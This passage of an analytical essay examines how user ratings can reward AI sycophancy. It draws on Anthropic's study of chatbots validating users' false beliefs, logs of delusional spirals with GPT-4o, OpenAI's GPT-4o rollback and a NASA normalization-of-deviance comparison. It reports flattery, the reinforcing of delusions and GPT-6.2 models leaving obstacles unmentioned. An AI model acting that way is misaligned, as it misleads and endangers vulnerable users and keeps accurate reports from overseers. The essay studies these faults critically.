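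The false beliefs most often began as users' own suspicions, which Claude validated, sometimes with words like "CONFIRMED". Users then built on its answers. Claude seldom invented the beliefs itself. Users also asked for moral verdicts and ready-made messages, and usually accepted what Claude gave them.

### How reliable the classification is

The team sampled 1,499,397 conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. To protect privacy, language models analyzed the conversations, and the researchers saw only counts and summaries. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, first filtered out 93% of the conversations, including purely technical requests. The larger Claude Opus 4.5 then rated the remaining 110,233 for each kind of potential, from none to severe.

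To check these ratings, a person labelled 50 conversations on the three kinds of potential and four risk factors, such as the user's vulnerability. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and was within one level 96% of the time. An error of one level can matter because the team's analysis of thumbs ratings counts moderate cases but not mild ones. In a separate check, Haiku wrongly set aside about 12% of the conversations that Opus would have rated moderate or severe.

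Fifty conversations are too few to validate such low rates. If Opus wrongly rated as severe for reality distortion one in 150 of the conversations it read, those mistakes would account for nearly two-thirds of the 0.076%. The figure is best read as a rough indication of scale, and Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their estimates as precise.

### What users rated highly

The ratings come from a separate collection of 563,612 conversations that users rated between October 2024 and November 2025. Of these ratings, 79.8% were thumbs-up. For each of the three kinds of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got a thumbs-up more often than this average. The pattern was consistent across subjects, so people being kinder about relationship advice than about broken code can't be the whole explanation.

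When a conversation contained signs that the harm had actually happened, thumbs-up rates fell well below average for distorted actions and value judgements. But people who had adopted false beliefs, and in some cases acted on them, still gave a thumbs-up more often than average.

The low ratings for distorted actions are partly a result of how the team identified these cases. One of the main signs was regret, such as users writing "it wasn't me" or "you made me do stupid things" after sending a message Claude had drafted. Someone who writes that is unlikely to click thumbs-up. People who acted on such advice and stayed content, or never mentioned it again, would not be in this group, so the result doesn't show that most people who act on such advice come to dislike it.

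The result for value judgements is even weaker. The team found no such cases in the December sample and could not find a clear example to check this classifier against.

The exception for false beliefs is the most important finding for a company that relies on ratings, because ratings can't correct a fault while the people it affects think it is helping them. Someone who regrets a text message knows that something went wrong, but someone convinced that their colleagues are spying on them may feel grateful to the assistant for uncovering it. Most users with false beliefs expressed continued belief rather than regret.

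However, the study compares different conversations, while the effect of training depends on how users would rate different answers to the same message. People who ask an assistant to run their lives may be generous raters who would have liked a more careful answer just as much. The analysis also treats each rating as covering a whole conversation, so a thumbs-up may be for another part of it.

### What a preference model rewards

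Sharma and colleagues tested how a preference model chose between answers to the same message. Anthropic had trained the model to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. The researchers wrote 3,600 artificial conversations in which the user's last message invited a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 that drew such answers most often. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated 32 answers to each, and the preference model selected the highest-scoring answer from increasingly large sets.

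Having the preference model pick from more answers barely changed the share of disempowering ones. It therefore didn't strongly favor these answers, which the thumbs ratings seem to do, but it didn't filter them out either. OpenAI believed that its primary reward signal had been holding sycophancy in check before the April 2025 update. Anthropic's preference model would not have done the same on these prompts.

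In one published example, a user with a report due at five has not eaten by one o'clock and asks Claude to "just decide for me". The preference model gave 0.84 to an answer that ordered the user to eat, take a break and then work for 45 minutes, and −0.14 to one that gave much the same advice but left the decision to the user. The classifier counted the first answer as disempowering, but a hungry and tired person might reasonably prefer it and come to no harm, so it is debatable whether the preference model should have penalised it.

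The classifier also sometimes labelled the same advice differently, either because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best" or for no visible reason. A preference model that seemed neutral on average could still have scored harmful answers above harmless ones on some prompts and below them on others, as the reward models tested by Shapira and colleagues did with answers that agreed with the user.

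### Why the rise over time has no clear cause

In the rated conversations, moderate and severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp increase around June 2025. The thumbs-up rate also rose, from 75.7% in October 2024 to 83.7% a year later.

Most of the 8-point rise in the thumbs-up rate can't be explained by Claude learning to please people by taking over their decisions. Conversations with moderate or severe potential stayed below 10% of the total, so even if users had given every one of them a thumbs-up, this would have added at most about 2.4 points to the October 2024 rate.

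Sharma and colleagues consider several explanations for the increase in disempowerment potential and can't choose between them:

- Conversations on personal subjects became a larger share of the ratings. This can't be the whole explanation, because potential also rose within those subjects.
- Users may have become more willing to tell Claude about their troubles, or more vulnerable people may have begun to leave ratings.
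- Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4 at about the time of the sharp increase. But the rates climbed over several months instead of jumping on release.
- As Claude improved, fewer people may have complained about simple failures, leaving other kinds of conversation as a larger share of the ratings.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the last explanation could account for. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, 757 of them positively, and 20 have disempowerment potential. If a better model prevents 96 complaints about broken code, 904 ratings remain. The thumbs-up rate rises to 83.7%, which matches the real increase, even though nobody likes any answer more than before. The share with disempowerment potential rises only from 2.0% to 2.2%, so a steep increase would also need another cause.

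The team also found that in the months when people talked more about mental health, a larger share of those conversations had disempowerment potential. The correlation was 0.92, but it covers only about 14 months, and two things that both grow over a year will be correlated even if neither affects the other.

Anthropic reports that sycophantic behaviour has declined across generations of its models. If so, the rise may be due more to changes in what people discuss with Claude, and who rates it, than to drift in the model. The logs don't show which explanation is right, because the models, the users and the raters all changed at the same time.

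### Who rates, and who comes back

Results from thumbs ratings depend on the few users who choose to rate. *Reading Between the Lines* (Nam, Salawa and Chandra, 2025) studied 372 developers using a coding assistant inside Google, who rated something in only 2% of their roughly 6,300 conversations over nine weeks. Ratings were even rarer among Meta's users, who sent hearts to about 0.1% of messages. The paper attributes the developers' low rate to a lack of motivation, since rating an answer means interrupting their work.

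They then used a language model to judge the tone of what developers typed next. About 7% of all messages were negative and 1% positive, whereas positive ratings outnumbered negative ones by four to one among Claude's thumbs ratings. The products and users differ, but so do the reasons for reacting. A developer has to describe a problem to get it fixed, and gains nothing by typing praise. A company's estimate of user satisfaction could therefore depend heavily on which reactions it counts.

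Ratings can also miss harm that appears after a conversation ends. Someone who loses a friend over a message an assistant drafted may never return to the conversation to say so. Sharma and colleagues therefore think their counts of actual harm are probably too low.

A fault can raise the average rating while harming a minority. In an invented example, a company tests a candid version and a flattering version, each on a thousand people who ask about business plans like the one for the village café. All of them rate the answer, and everyone whose business later fails had clicked thumbs-up.

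| | Candid version | Flattering version |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up straight after the conversation | 800 | 860 |
| People who open a business that fails | 20 | 100 |
| Thumbs-up if a tenth of them return and change their rating | 798 | 850 |
| Thumbs-up if all of them do | 780 | 760 |

The flattering version leads by 6 percentage points at first and by about 5 after a tenth of the disappointed owners have come back. The candid version overtakes it only if more than three-quarters of them do. In the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, ratings fell sharply once people knew the outcome, but the researchers had asked everyone to rate again.

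### What users write instead of clicking

Reactions that users type into the conversation are more common than clicks, but they are also biased. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) examines two public collections of conversations. People in LMSYS were mostly testing and comparing models, while those in WildChat used a free version of ChatGPT's models for everyday tasks.

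In both collections, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic than average. When the researchers read examples, they found users praising the model for answering requests it should have refused. In LMSYS, some users praised the model to encourage it to go further. A developer who trains a model to repeat whatever earned praise would reward some of its safety failures.

Liu and colleagues also trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, on this feedback. One method made answers that users had praised more likely and those they had criticized less likely. After this training on feedback from LMSYS, Vicuna scored the same as before on a test of short questions, but its score on a test of longer, harder ones fell from 26.0 to 21.3. Mistral improved a little on both.

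In a second method, a stronger model used what the complaints said to rewrite the criticized answers, and the small models learned from the rewrites. Vicuna scored higher on the short questions after learning from these rewrites than after learning from answers the stronger model had written from scratch (6.68 against 6.53), but lower on the hard ones (24.5 against 28.7). One possible reason for the lower score is that learning to guess what dissatisfied users wanted makes a model worse at following precise instructions.

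Don-Yehiya and colleagues reply that the feedback is useful and that AI judges miss many of the corrections it makes possible. This objection may apply to both of these tests, since an AI judge scored them. But in their own experiments, models only corrected individual answers and received no training, so the results don't show that training on complaints would work.

They also measured how the detail in a complaint affects repair. Telling the larger of their two models only that something was wrong raised its repair rate by about 3 percentage points, naming the problem raised it by about 6, and explaining the solution by about 9. A bare thumbs-down is like the first hint, which helped about a third as much as explaining the solution.

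### Logs from harmed users

For *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages from 19 people who reported psychological harm from using chatbots. Many of these people belonged to a support group, and most of the messages came from conversations with GPT-4o. A language model labelled the messages using 28 categories that the researchers had developed, and its labels matched the researchers' majority judgement on 78% of a test sample.

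More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed at least one marker of sycophancy. This figure probably overstates flattery, because one marker was summarizing what the user had just said, which good listeners also do. A better measure is the 37.5% of messages that attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas.

After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued on average more than twice as long as after other messages. They also tended to continue longer after the chatbot implied that it was conscious. At Google, by contrast, Nam and colleagues found that conversations with a negative tone were the longest, at about ten turns, compared with six for positive ones and four for neutral ones. A conversation may therefore run long because the user is in love or because their code still doesn't work.

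Moore and colleagues don't claim that romantic messages caused the longer conversations. People who are becoming attached to a chatbot may both express that attachment and talk for longer. The study also has no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show whether flattery was more common in the harmful conversations. It includes only people who eventually recognized the harm, or whose families did. The users in Anthropic's data who still believed their conspiracy theories would not have volunteered.

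### Finding faults in conversations that users liked

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) reports that, in a sample from March and April 2026, a classifier found sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, and in 25% of those about relationships. The rate was 18% when users had objected to something Claude wrote and 9% when they had not. If the objections caused this difference, users can push a model towards agreement within a single conversation, before any training takes place.

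Engineers identified the kinds of objection that tended to make Claude give way and wrote artificial conversations about relationships around them. During training, the reward came from another copy of Claude, which graded the answers against the company's written principles, and not from users' approval. The engineers tested the new models on real conversations in which earlier models had been sycophantic, taken from those users had shared through the thumbs buttons. The new model continued each conversation from partway through, as if it had written the earlier replies itself. In relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6.

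Here Anthropic used feedback to find a fault and test for it, with a standard that doesn't depend on what users liked. Anthropic notes that much else changed between the two models, so it can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training data. Transcripts also can't show whether Claude changed anyone's mind, or whom people would have asked instead. The company suggests interviewing users after they receive guidance. Interviews could reveal regret that users never mention in the chat, but to learn whether the advice caused it, Anthropic would also have to give similar users different advice at random.

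## Normalization of deviance and OpenAI's record after the rollback

Anthropic found a fault in conversations that users had liked, and reduced it. But an organization can find a fault, study it and decide to live with it. Diane Vaughan documented such a case at NASA in the years before 28 January 1986, when the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off and all seven people on board died. NASA had plenty of feedback, because engineers examined the faulty part after almost every flight, but what they saw helped them to accept the damage.

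### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The shuttle's two booster rockets were made of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings, a primary and a backup, sealed each joint. The designers expected that hot gas would never touch the rings. The table, based on the report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident, shows what happened when it did, including decisions by Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters.

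| Date | What engineers found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| November 1981 | Gas had burned 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Left it out of the top-level review before the next flight |
| February 1984 | Damage to primary rings in two joints | Approved the next flight, "accepting the possibility of some O-ring erosion" |
| January 1985, the coldest launch until then | Gas had passed primary rings, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Called the condition "not desirable but … acceptable" |
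| April 1985 | One primary ring had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed, and gas had eroded its backup | Put a formal constraint on launches, then waived it for six flights in a row |
| December 1985 | Signs of damage on eight of the year's nine flights | Thiokol asked, at NASA's request, to close the problem, and the tracking system listed it as closed five days before the accident |

Vaughan (1997), in *Targets for Firefighting Safety*, explains how experienced engineers could go on like this. Her account comes down to four steps:

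1. An anomaly appears. The design allowed for no damage, so engineers first saw a burned ring as a sign of danger.
2. They judge it acceptable. Their analysis suggested that the joint could tolerate the damage and that the backup ring would hold if the primary failed.
3. It recurs without disaster. Each safe return strengthened the belief that the shuttle could fly with damaged rings.
4. It becomes the new baseline. Engineers compared new damage with damage they had already accepted, and no longer with the original design.

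Vaughan considers the first acceptance the critical one because it set a precedent for the others. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003), on the loss of a second shuttle, compares NASA's record of past anomalies to "an elastic waistband" that stretched to hold larger ones.

Thiokol had calculated that gas could remove at most 0.090 inches of a ring, and a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed in a laboratory test. Engineers treated the difference, about 5%, as a safety margin. The calculation assumed that the ring would seal, but the ring that failed in April 1985 did not, and it lost almost twice the supposed maximum. NASA blamed an inadequate leak test and kept flying the shuttle.

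The leak test probably caused some of the damage. Engineers checked each joint by forcing air into it, and the air blew holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. After NASA raised the test pressure, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints rose from 12% to 56%, and it reached 88% after NASA raised the pressure again. Engineers knew about the holes but wanted to be sure the rings were properly seated.

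Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* explains that engineers could see how the O-rings had held up in flight only after the boosters came back. They then made repairs and flew again, and the repairs seemed to work because the shuttle kept returning. Sometimes several flights without damage followed a damaged one, so engineers thought they had solved the problem. They attributed the damage of January 1985 partly to three freezing nights in Florida, which they did not expect to see again. When damage began to appear on nearly every flight, its regularity reassured them that they understood it.

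A safe return was weak evidence of safety, though. The shuttle had flown 24 times before Challenger's last launch. If every flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, there would still have been about a 38% chance of 24 safe returns in a row.

The condition of the rings was much better evidence, but on the night before the launch managers looked at only part of it. They compared the temperatures of the flights that had come back with damage and saw no pattern. When the Commission later included the undamaged flights, it found damage on only 3 of the 20 flights with ring temperatures of 66°F or above, but on all four flights at 63°F or below. A company that studies only its thumbs-down conversations likewise leaves out the cases it needs for comparison.

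The Commission concluded that NASA accepted growing risks apparently because it "got away with it last time", and one of its members, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared this to Russian roulette. Vaughan disagrees that people were knowingly gambling. She found that managers had followed every launch rule, and that the engineers who protested the night before the launch had repeatedly recommended flying earlier missions. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board agrees with her, arguing that each decision seemed correct when NASA considered one launch at a time. However, Vaughan worked on the Board's staff, so its support is not independent.

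Vaughan's *System Effects* also gives several reasons why nobody else stopped the flights. NASA had to keep to its schedule to secure funding, and would not delay a launch to investigate a problem the shuttle seemed to tolerate. Senior reviewers also depended on the project teams for information. An 18-page briefing on the January 1985 damage, which warned about cold, reached the top-level review as a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. NASA also expected numbers rather than intuition, and on the night before Challenger's last launch, the engineers who feared the cold had too little data to persuade managers.

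### The version OpenAI restored

OpenAI's nearest equivalent to the first burned ring is the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, which it called GG internally. OpenAI restored GG after withdrawing the April update, HH. Altman had complained that both updates were sycophantic.

OpenAI told users that they now had a version with "more balanced responses". The responses were more balanced than HH's, but the Model Spec's rule against flattering users is a much harder standard to meet than flattering them less than HH did. To Vima's *Inside OpenAI's Decision to Kill the AI Model That People Loved*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report from February 2026, says the restored model "remained sycophantic". OpenAI's account of the rollback gives no sycophancy score for either version, so outsiders can't tell how far GG was from the Spec.

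The decision to restore GG that weekend is weak evidence of normalization, because engineers needed a version they could put back quickly and, without a sycophancy test, could not easily tell which older version would have been better. The following months are stronger evidence, since GPT-4o remained the default model until August. By keeping GG for its technical gains, OpenAI had accepted a known departure from its standard for other benefits, much as NASA had.

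The step in which the fault recurs without disaster fits OpenAI less well. NASA's engineers could see the damage to the rings, and until 1986 nobody had died from it. Some of OpenAI's users were already coming to serious harm, but the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. It could see from its usage figures that people kept coming back, and anyone watching those figures would have thought GG was safe.

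OpenAI's first response to this kind of danger had also been more cautious than NASA's. In 2020, Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, ran on OpenAI's technology, and many of its users fell in love with their companions. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI employees argued over whether to allow this. Some thought it too risky, while others thought adults should be free to choose. OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its models for adult content. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research at OpenAI, later said that some of the harm to users had been foreseen.

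### Success as an answer to warnings

NASA's safe flights made the engineers' worries look exaggerated. GPT-4o's popularity may have made staff warnings about LUPO, OpenAI's method of training on users' choices between two answers, look exaggerated too. In Wall Street Journal passages quoted by the blogger ziyunli, early versions of GPT-4o that OpenAI engineers had trained heavily on these choices improved little on internal science or reasoning tests. But users liked the model, and the engineers kept using the method.

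This is the closest match to Vaughan's account. OpenAI had to weigh a warning about long-term harm against a measurable success that did not disprove the warning. LUPO also resembles NASA's leak test in one respect, because OpenAI used side-by-side choices both to check its models and to train them. If users' choices favoured flattery, training on more of them would make the problem worse while the results looked better.

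Commercial pressure grew after the rollback. In October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version was not connecting with users. The goals in an accompanying memo included raising daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

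OpenAI had reason to be careful with such a goal. It and researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) had surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people who used the chatbot daily for a month. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them, since lonely people may use ChatGPT more. Under the goal, someone who asked one question a day counted as much as someone who talked all night, but a chatbot that people find hard to leave would still help to meet it.

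The same month, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues" and was ready to let ChatGPT be more of a friend again. The company also planned to allow erotic conversations for adults, which would reverse its position from the time of Replika. OpenAI loosened its standard deliberately and in public, whereas NASA's engineers did not notice how far theirs had moved.

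In December Altman went further and declared a "code red". Kahn, Oreskovic and Clifford (2025) report in *Inside OpenAI's fragile lead in the AI race* that he postponed advertising and other projects so that staff could concentrate on ChatGPT for eight weeks. Google's Gemini app had grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million. According to The Information, several OpenAI employees had noticed that making the model more intelligent no longer seemed to matter to most ChatGPT users. That would make users' preferences a more attractive guide for developing the model.

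Altman's memo asked for "better use of user signals". Schechner and colleagues read this as a call for more reliance on one-click feedback, the kind of data that had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. They write that Altman believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects and could now enjoy the benefits, such as more daily users. Tangermann reports in *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats* that Altman also wanted the company to lead LM Arena, a public ranking based on users' choices between two answers.

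"Better use" could mean giving users' choices more weight, or filtering them so that they reward flattery less. According to Georgetown Law, the head of the Model Behavior team had said after the April rollback that OpenAI "didn't bake in enough nuance" when it used this feedback. Altman may have meant to correct that. His reasoning still resembles Thiokol's, which was that a repair and a safety margin made it reasonable to continue. Whether his reasoning was sound depends on how well OpenAI had measured its margin.

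### A correction that users resisted

Much of OpenAI's response doesn't fit a pattern of gradual acceptance. It withdrew HH within days, sped up its work on sycophancy tests and promised to let concerns about behaviour block a launch. In August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with the less validating GPT-5. The MIT researchers found GPT-5 much better in simulated mental health crises, although it still responded poorly when people described feeling addicted to chatbots. OpenAI also began encouraging users to take breaks in long sessions and looking for signs of emotional attachment. It found heightened signs in 0.15% of users, which would be about 1.2 million people.

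When OpenAI removed GPT-4o, many users protested so strongly that the company restored access for paying customers within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Days earlier, OpenAI had admitted in a statement quoted by Willison that GPT-4o sometimes "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency".

User feedback was now working against a correction. In April a vocal group had complained that ChatGPT flattered them, and in August another vocal group wanted a flattering model back. OpenAI gave way to both. It could not determine which group was right from the number or intensity of complaints, because the answer depended on how GPT-4o was affecting people.

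But the protesters wanted more than flattery. OpenAI (2026) explained that some subscribers needed more time to move their creative work to another model, and that they liked GPT-4o's warmth and conversational style. People can also grieve for a model for reasons other than flattery. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* describes a funeral that admirers of Anthropic's Claude 3 held less than two weeks before GPT-5 came out. A company could meet some of these wishes, for instance by giving more notice, without making its models more sycophantic.

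OpenAI brought GPT-4o back only for subscribers, which kept it away from most users. But this left the model with people who cared enough to pay for it and look for it in a menu, probably including some of those most attached to it. In October, Altman described it as a model "that some users really love" and said it was harming others. He promised to keep it available for the time being.

OpenAI finally removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, though developers could still use it in their own products. The company said publicly that only 0.1% of users chose it each day and that newer models now had the qualities people had asked for. The figure was low partly because OpenAI let only subscribers choose the model. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that another reason was OpenAI's difficulty containing the model's potential for harm.

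More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, or about one in 40,000 of ChatGPT's weekly users, assuming nobody signed twice. Some had serious reasons. A marketer in Arizona told the Journal that GPT-4o had talked him out of suicide. The Human Line Project, a support group for people harmed by chatbots, had collected about 300 cases of delusions, most of which involved GPT-4o. These accounts don't show whether the model did more good than harm, because the campaign attracted grateful users and the support group attracted injured ones. GPT-4o had also been the default for over a year, so it would appear in many cases of either kind.

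OpenAI wrote that feedback from GPT-4o's admirers "directly shaped" GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which were meant to have more appealing personalities. Users then complained that GPT-5.1 was overfamiliar. OpenAI also added controls for warmth and enthusiasm, which let users make their own chatbot warmer without changing everyone else's. But someone whose delusions the chatbot is encouraging may well choose the warmest setting.

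### Pressure from courts and state governments

Lawsuits have made it harder for OpenAI to treat these harms as a normal consequence of running a popular product. By February 2026 a California judge had consolidated 13 cases involving users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered breakdowns or, in at least one case, killed someone else. By December there were 33 coordinated cases. Lawyers for the victims compare ChatGPT to social media and accuse OpenAI of putting engagement before safety. They also credit their lawsuits with the removal of GPT-4o. OpenAI has not confirmed that, and the courts have yet to decide whether it is liable for the model's design.

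State attorneys general are interested in the same question. They have subpoenaed OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, so they don't depend on the company's summaries the way NASA's senior reviewers depended on the project teams.

OpenAI's public message has changed too. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Reset* (2026) describes a new "safety-first approach" in August, when the company was also trying to catch up with Anthropic's revenue. Altman admitted to "some missteps", but he was talking about products and research. The promise to put safety first means more in August 2026 than it would have during Code Orange, because OpenAI had more to lose by keeping it.

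OpenAI's latest models are a small test of whether the company comes to accept known faults as normal. It released GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol even though, in two tests, they left obstacles unmentioned more often than the previous model did. OpenAI published this result and added instructions to Codex that reduced the problem. NASA also launched with a known fault and a partial repair, although its top-level reviewers heard less about the seals than OpenAI told the public about these omissions. If OpenAI only requires its next model to do as well as GPT-6.2, it will have made the omissions its baseline.

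### How well the comparison holds

Vaughan's account explains some of OpenAI's behaviour well. In April, OpenAI gave good figures more weight than the testers' unease, much as NASA gave its demand for data more weight than the engineers' fear of the cold. Competition discouraged the company from stopping. GPT-4o's popularity also gave engineers a reason to discount warnings about the training that had contributed to it.

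An organization can normalize a fault while some of its members object, if their objections don't change the official judgement. At Thiokol, the engineer Roger Boisjoly warned his managers in writing in July 1985 of "a catastrophe of the highest order", and in October another engineer began a report with the word "HELP!" So the years of argument among OpenAI's staff about sycophancy and emotional reliance don't count against the comparison.

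A better counterargument is that OpenAI withdrew HH in days, while NASA never grounded the shuttle to fix the seals before the accident. But HH was an extreme case that the public could see, and NASA also stopped launches to correct faults it considered obviously dangerous, such as a cracked fuel duct. Normalization affects milder faults, and OpenAI took months to replace GG.

OpenAI's record differs from normalization of deviance most clearly in what people knew. In Vaughan's account, nobody intended to lower the standard, and the people involved saw where their decisions were leading only afterwards. Altman publicly acknowledged that GPT-4o harmed some users and still kept it available for several more months, weighing known risks against customers' wishes and the company's income. If that was wrong, the fault was in the decision, because better monitoring would have told OpenAI little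 that it did not already know.

OpenAI's record in the months between the rollback and GPT-5 is more ambiguous. OpenAI knew that GG flattered people, but it was only beginning to learn how badly this affected some of them. It may have been working on a replacement as fast as it could, or its staff may have stopped thinking of GG as a problem because HH had been so much worse.

Frequent releases can help correct a model or let it drift. Each release is a chance to notice a fault, but it also creates a new version to compare the next one with. NASA took almost five years to fly the 24 shuttle missions before the Challenger accident. Cursor, at its fastest pace of one version every five hours, could make 24 releases in five days. If a company at that pace compared each version only with the last, its baseline could shift much faster than NASA's did.

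The company's structure may also matter. OpenAI has moved the Model Behavior team, whose warning about HH it overruled, into the group that handles post-training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT's personality*. The team may now find it easier to influence a model before it is finished. But its members also report to the head of the group whose work they criticize, and Vaughan found that NASA's safety staff were weaker because they depended on the organization they were supposed to check.

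OpenAI's internal records could show how far its standards moved. The most useful records would be the results of one fixed sycophancy test on every version of GPT-4o and its successors, and the score OpenAI required for each release. If OpenAI relaxed the required score after a popular model failed to meet it, that would be strong evidence of normalization. If the requirement stayed the same or became stricter, it would look more like OpenAI was slow to fix the problem.

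Minutes of the launch reviews would show whether testers' objections ever stopped a release, and what managers wrote when they overruled the testers. Records from May to August 2025 would show whether anyone formally decided to keep GG and, if so, for how long and with what estimate of the harm. Comparing how much weight users' choices had in training before and after the code red would show what Altman's "better use" meant in practice. The attorneys general have already asked for some of the relevant documents, and the families' lawyers can seek others in court.
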